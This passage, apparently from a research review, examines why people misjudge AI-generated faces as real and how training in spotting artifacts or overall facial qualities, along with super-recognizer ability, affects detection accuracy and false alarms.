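Ivory and colleagues found some evidence that measured and perceived averageness differ. Their participants rated 20 of the Firefly faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd than photographs (3.18 against 3.05 out of 5), even though Firefly faces overall have more average shapes. However, the participants knew that some faces were synthetic and had just judged whether each one was real, which may have influenced their ratings.

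Averageness explains trust better, but not for every kind of face. Ivory and Nightingale found that trust rose with averageness in ten of the 24 groups and fell in one. The link was strongest for StyleGAN2 faces of White women, with no clear link for synthetic East Asian faces. Across all eight StyleGAN2 groups, trust rose by about 0.3 points on average for each standard deviation of averageness. That would account for roughly 0.15 of the 0.33 points by which people trusted StyleGAN2 faces more than photographs. It can't explain the even greater trust in Firefly faces, which were no more average.

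Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, argues that averageness is also an insufficient explanation because how real a face looks depends on what people compare it with. Gauthier paired poor-quality webcam photographs with ChatGPT-generated faces in a similar style, though the generated faces still looked more polished. Most people judged the synthetic faces to be real, including faces that were not White. People made this mistake more often when the two faces in a pair were of the same race and gender than when the same faces appeared in mismatched pairs. Matching probably made the difference in polish more obvious, and people seem to have taken the more polished face for the real one.

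## Whether feedback, training or a talent for faces raises accuracy

The rating studies suggest that people notice the differences between synthetic faces and photographs but misread them, so a lesson might correct the mistake. Most lessons have taught people to look for rendering artifacts, such as mismatched earrings. Two newer programs teach what synthetic faces look like overall. Both kinds seem to help, but a higher detection rate alone is weak evidence of better accuracy, because people who only become more suspicious also catch more synthetic faces.

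### Looking for flaws

In their second experiment, Nightingale and Farid gave 219 new people a short lesson on common artifacts and told them after every face whether they had been right. Their accuracy averaged 59.0%, compared with 48.2% for the untrained people in the first experiment. Both groups judged 128 faces from the same set of 800, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

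The constant feedback seems to have added little to the lesson, since accuracy did not improve over the session. Nightingale and Farid attribute this to some synthetic faces having no visible flaws. They had also removed images with obvious flaws from the set, so participants had few obvious flaws to find.

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, tested whether training helps people recognize unscreened StyleGAN2 faces. They randomly assigned 280 people to four groups. One group looked at 20 labeled synthetic faces, another read an illustrated list of ten telltale signs, and a third read the list and also saw reminders under every test image. The control group ranked greeting messages instead. Everyone then judged 20 images, and the half who scored higher earned a bonus.

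The control group scored 59.7%, the group that saw labeled examples 60.5%, and the two groups with the list 64.2% and 64.3%, but these differences were not statistically significant. Gray and colleagues describe the result as about 60% with training and 51% without, but the 51% is the control group's detection rate, not its accuracy. The list may still have helped a little. The study was designed to detect moderate differences and could easily have missed one of four or five percentage points.

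Some of the ten signs were much more reliable than others. When people cited accessories that don't make sense, the sign they used most, they were wrong almost as often as they were right. When they cited mismatched earrings, they were right about eight times for every time they were wrong. But few images have mismatched earrings, and a fraudster can easily avoid using those that do.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, used faces generated by StyleGAN2 and by diffusion models. Their 184 participants judged 16 images, then had either a training session or an optional five-minute coffee break, and judged 16 more. The training taught people to examine a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and showed them examples of artifacts. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1% in the trained group and from 68.1% to 68.3% in the untrained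 group.

Trained people caught 79% of the synthetic faces, up from 57%, but they also called 37% of the photographs synthetic, up from 22%, so their overall accuracy rose only slightly. Most of the improvement in detection came from the StyleGAN2 faces, for which the detection rate rose from 25% to 63%, while the control group's stayed at about 24%. Participants already caught 89% of the diffusion faces before the training, so they had little room to improve on those.

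The trained group's accuracy rose from about 52% to 63% if StyleGAN2 faces and photographs are weighted equally and the diffusion faces are left out. That gain is close to the one in Nightingale and Farid's experiment, but each half of this test included only four StyleGAN2 faces.

### Super-recognizers

Gray and colleagues recruited 283 super-recognizers and 381 people of ordinary ability to test whether a similar lesson with StyleGAN3 faces helps either group. The super-recognizers had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of face memory or matching. In the lesson, which took about five minutes, participants were shown the flaws in six synthetic faces, got feedback on ten practice trials, and then saw the flawed faces again. The trained and untrained participants were different people.

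In the test with one face at a time, the lesson raised ordinary participants' detection rate (not their accuracy) from 31% to 51%. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from −0.49 to −0.07, which is about chance, so they no longer tended to mistake one kind of face for the other but still couldn't tell them apart. Super-recognizers' detection rate rose from 41% to 64%, and their d′ rose from 0.02, also about chance, to 0.74.

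The table shows how often people in three of these studies called each kind of face synthetic, with and without training. The false-alarm rates for Gray and colleagues' participants are estimates from the groups' average d′ and response bias, and could be a few percentage points off.

| Participants | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bray and colleagues, list with reminders | 52% → 69% | 32% → 40% |
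| Rehman and colleagues | 57% → 79% | 22% → 37% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary ability | 31% → 51% | about 46% → 51% |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognizers | 41% → 64% | about 37% → 36% |

Only the super-recognizers detected more synthetic faces without also judging more real faces to be synthetic. The other groups' detection rates were higher partly because they were more willing to answer "synthetic".

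In the test with pairs of faces, training raised the share of correct choices from 42% to 48% among ordinary participants and from 54% to 64% among super-recognizers. A general tendency to call faces real or AI-generated can't affect the score in this test, so these gains of 6 and 10 percentage points are probably the best measure of how much five minutes of looking at flaws improves accuracy.

The pair test results also cast doubt on Gray and colleagues' argument that the effect of training can't come from a few faces with obvious flaws, because training helped with most of the synthetic images. In the single-face test, the detection rate among ordinary participants rose by more than 10 points for 47 of the 80 synthetic faces, but greater suspicion alone would raise it for almost every face. In the pair test, accuracy rose that much for only 30 faces and fell for 28, though some of this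 is chance, since only about 60 people judged each face.

Trained participants also took longer to answer. In the single-face test, ordinary participants typically took about 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without, and among those with training, the slower ones tended to do better. So some of the benefit may come from looking more carefully, which people could do without training.

Sensitivity to how average a face is seems a more likely explanation for super-recognizers' advantage than skill at spotting flaws. If they were already better at spotting flaws, a lesson about flaws should have helped them less than it helped other people, but it helped them at least as much. Dunn and colleagues used neural networks for face recognition to place real and synthetic faces in face-space, where average faces lie near the center. The synthetic faces were closer to the center, and super-recognizers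 were more likely to call a face synthetic if it was near the center. Other participants showed no such tendency, which is consistent with Ivory and Nightingale finding no clear link between averageness and the accuracy of untrained people.

The super-recognizers' advantage is modest, however. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in Dunn and colleagues' test of 200 White faces, 36 super-recognizers scored 57.3% and 89 motivated people with above-average face skills scored 50.7%. The super-recognizers were about 15 points ahead of a more typical sample. Scores also overlapped a lot, and some of the best came from people who were not super-recognizers. James Dunn thinks that even people who are bad at recognizing faces might be good at this task.

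Super-recognizers were more often right when they felt confident, but the other group was not. Combining the answers of eight super-recognizers also raised accuracy considerably, while combining the others' answers made no difference. This would make sense if the others shared the same misconceptions, because a majority vote cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person but reinforces mistakes that most people make.

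### Learning what synthetic faces look like

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to use their impression of the whole face. The training drew attention to six qualities from the study behind the lens model: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

The participants received no explicit instructions on how to use these qualities. The researchers had learned in a similar way. Clare Sutherland, one of the team, recalls in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that they gradually got a feel for which faces looked synthetic as they worked with the images. But seeing a small number of such faces may not be enough, since Bray and colleagues' participants gained almost nothing from looking at 20 labeled examples.

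All 45 participants in the main study improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled on faces not included in the training. Accuracy can only double if it starts at 50% or lower, so a large part of the gain probably came from correcting the usual misreading. If they started at about 43%, like the participants in Miller and colleagues' new test, they would have finished at around 80%. The best were nearly perfect. After training, the participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy. Dawel and colleagues tested other people twice without training and found that practice could not explain the gains.

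A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with new people. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy in detecting synthetic faces rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. Starting from 43%, accuracy would have reached about 73% if the figure means percentage points, but only about 56% if it means 30% of the original score. Eric Mah, who worked on the replication, says the new group improved "just as much" as the first, which suggests the rise was in percentage points. Participants also became faster, whereas people in Gray and colleagues' study who learned to look for flaws took longer than untrained people.

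Tina Seabrooke, Mansi Pattni and colleagues at the University of Southampton developed a related program called DISCERN-AI. It takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts, according to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). In the first, people learn about qualities that mislead them, such as good proportions. In the second, they learn about useful signs they overlook, such as very high image quality. In the third, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help. A University of Southampton overview of the planned research describes practice blocks, each focused on one feature, in which people guess whether each image is real and then learn the answer.

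*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on this program, with 661 participants and StyleGAN2 faces. The first compared people before and after training, and the second compared trained people with others who did a different task. The last two used a shortened version and tested people immediately and 20 days later. Participants always did worse than chance without training and better than chance with it, even after 20 days. Trained participants caught more synthetic faces and wrongly suspected fewer real ones, so they had not just become more suspicious.

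### Which lessons will last

Dawel and colleagues seem too harsh in calling training to find artifacts largely ineffective, given the 11-point difference in Nightingale and Farid's experiments and the similar gain on StyleGAN2 faces in Rehman and colleagues' test. Training on overall impressions looks more effective, but some of it lasted up to an hour, compared with five minutes for Gray and colleagues' training. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to one kind of training or the other for the same amount of time, so the content of the training may not be the only reason for the difference.

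The 20-day result is the best evidence that the benefits of any of this training last. Gray and colleagues did not retest people later, and ANU reports that Dawel's team is still working to make its training shorter and its benefits last.

The signs that people are taught to look for may also disappear as generators improve, especially if those signs are flaws. Gray and colleagues cite two studies of morphed passport photographs, which blend the faces of different people so that they can share a document. Training helped in the first study, where the images had flaws such as blurred hair and jawlines. In the second, the researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, and the training had no effect.

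Overall impressions may remain useful for longer, because they reflect how generators tend to reproduce what is common in their training pictures. Ivory and Nightingale found that the shapes of faces from Firefly, a diffusion model, were about as average as those from StyleGAN2, which gives this some support. But people in another study rated Firefly faces as slightly more likely to stand out than photographs. Someone using a text prompt can also ask for a crooked nose, and a fraudster who knows about the training can choose a less polished face. Dawel says the team still needs to find out whether the training works for faces from generators other than StyleGAN.

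If it doesn't, people may keep trusting what they learned. Bray and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this. When people in the control group called an image synthetic, they were right about 62% of the time and rated their confidence at 5.9 on a nine-point scale. When people who had read the list once did so, they were right only slightly more often, about 65% of the time, but their confidence was much higher, at 7.0.

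Dawel gives a similar explanation for untrained people's confidence. In ANU's account of the earlier study, she says many have played with tools like ChatGPT or DALL·E and wrongly assume that the most advanced synthetic faces look like the ones those tools make. Training could create the same false confidence once the generators change, though her team found that it made confidence more accurate for the kind of face people had trained on, and only for that kind. A good test would be to train people on StyleGAN faces, show them ChatGPT faces without telling them about the switch, and see whether their confidence falls along with their accuracy.

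### What a trained person's suspicion is worth

When few profile pictures are synthetic, most of the pictures an untrained person suspects would be real, and training may not change that. Suppose 5% of the pictures on a network are synthetic, and a viewer does about as well as Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognizers, catching 64% of the synthetic faces and wrongly flagging 36% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, this viewer would flag 32 of the 50 synthetic faces and 342 of the 950 real ones, so only about 9% of the flagged pictures would be synthetic.

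The 5% is an illustration. The University of Southampton mentions a study that found more than 7,000 accounts on X posting spam with AI-generated profile pictures, but that count doesn't show what share of all accounts use such pictures. If the share were one in 1,000, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct.

For half of a viewer's flags to be correct when 5% of faces are synthetic, the viewer would have to flag only about 3% of real faces while still catching 64% of the synthetic ones. None of the groups in the table came close to that. The DISCERN-AI results suggest that false alarms can be reduced. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) also found that 30 minutes of training raised the accuracy of 32 intelligence analysts by 9 points, mostly because they recognized more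 of the real images. The test covered AI-generated images in general, so the result may not apply to faces.

The mistakes would probably affect some people more than others. Viewers who learn to associate very symmetrical, attractive faces with AI may be more likely to suspect real people who have them.

Trained people could be more useful for checking accounts that look suspicious for other reasons. Dawel, Mah and colleagues suggest combining human judgment with detection algorithms. If an algorithm selected a set of pictures and half were synthetic, 64% of the faces the same viewer flagged would be synthetic, instead of 9%. This assumes that the viewer would be no more likely to misjudge the real faces the algorithm wrongly selected than other real faces.
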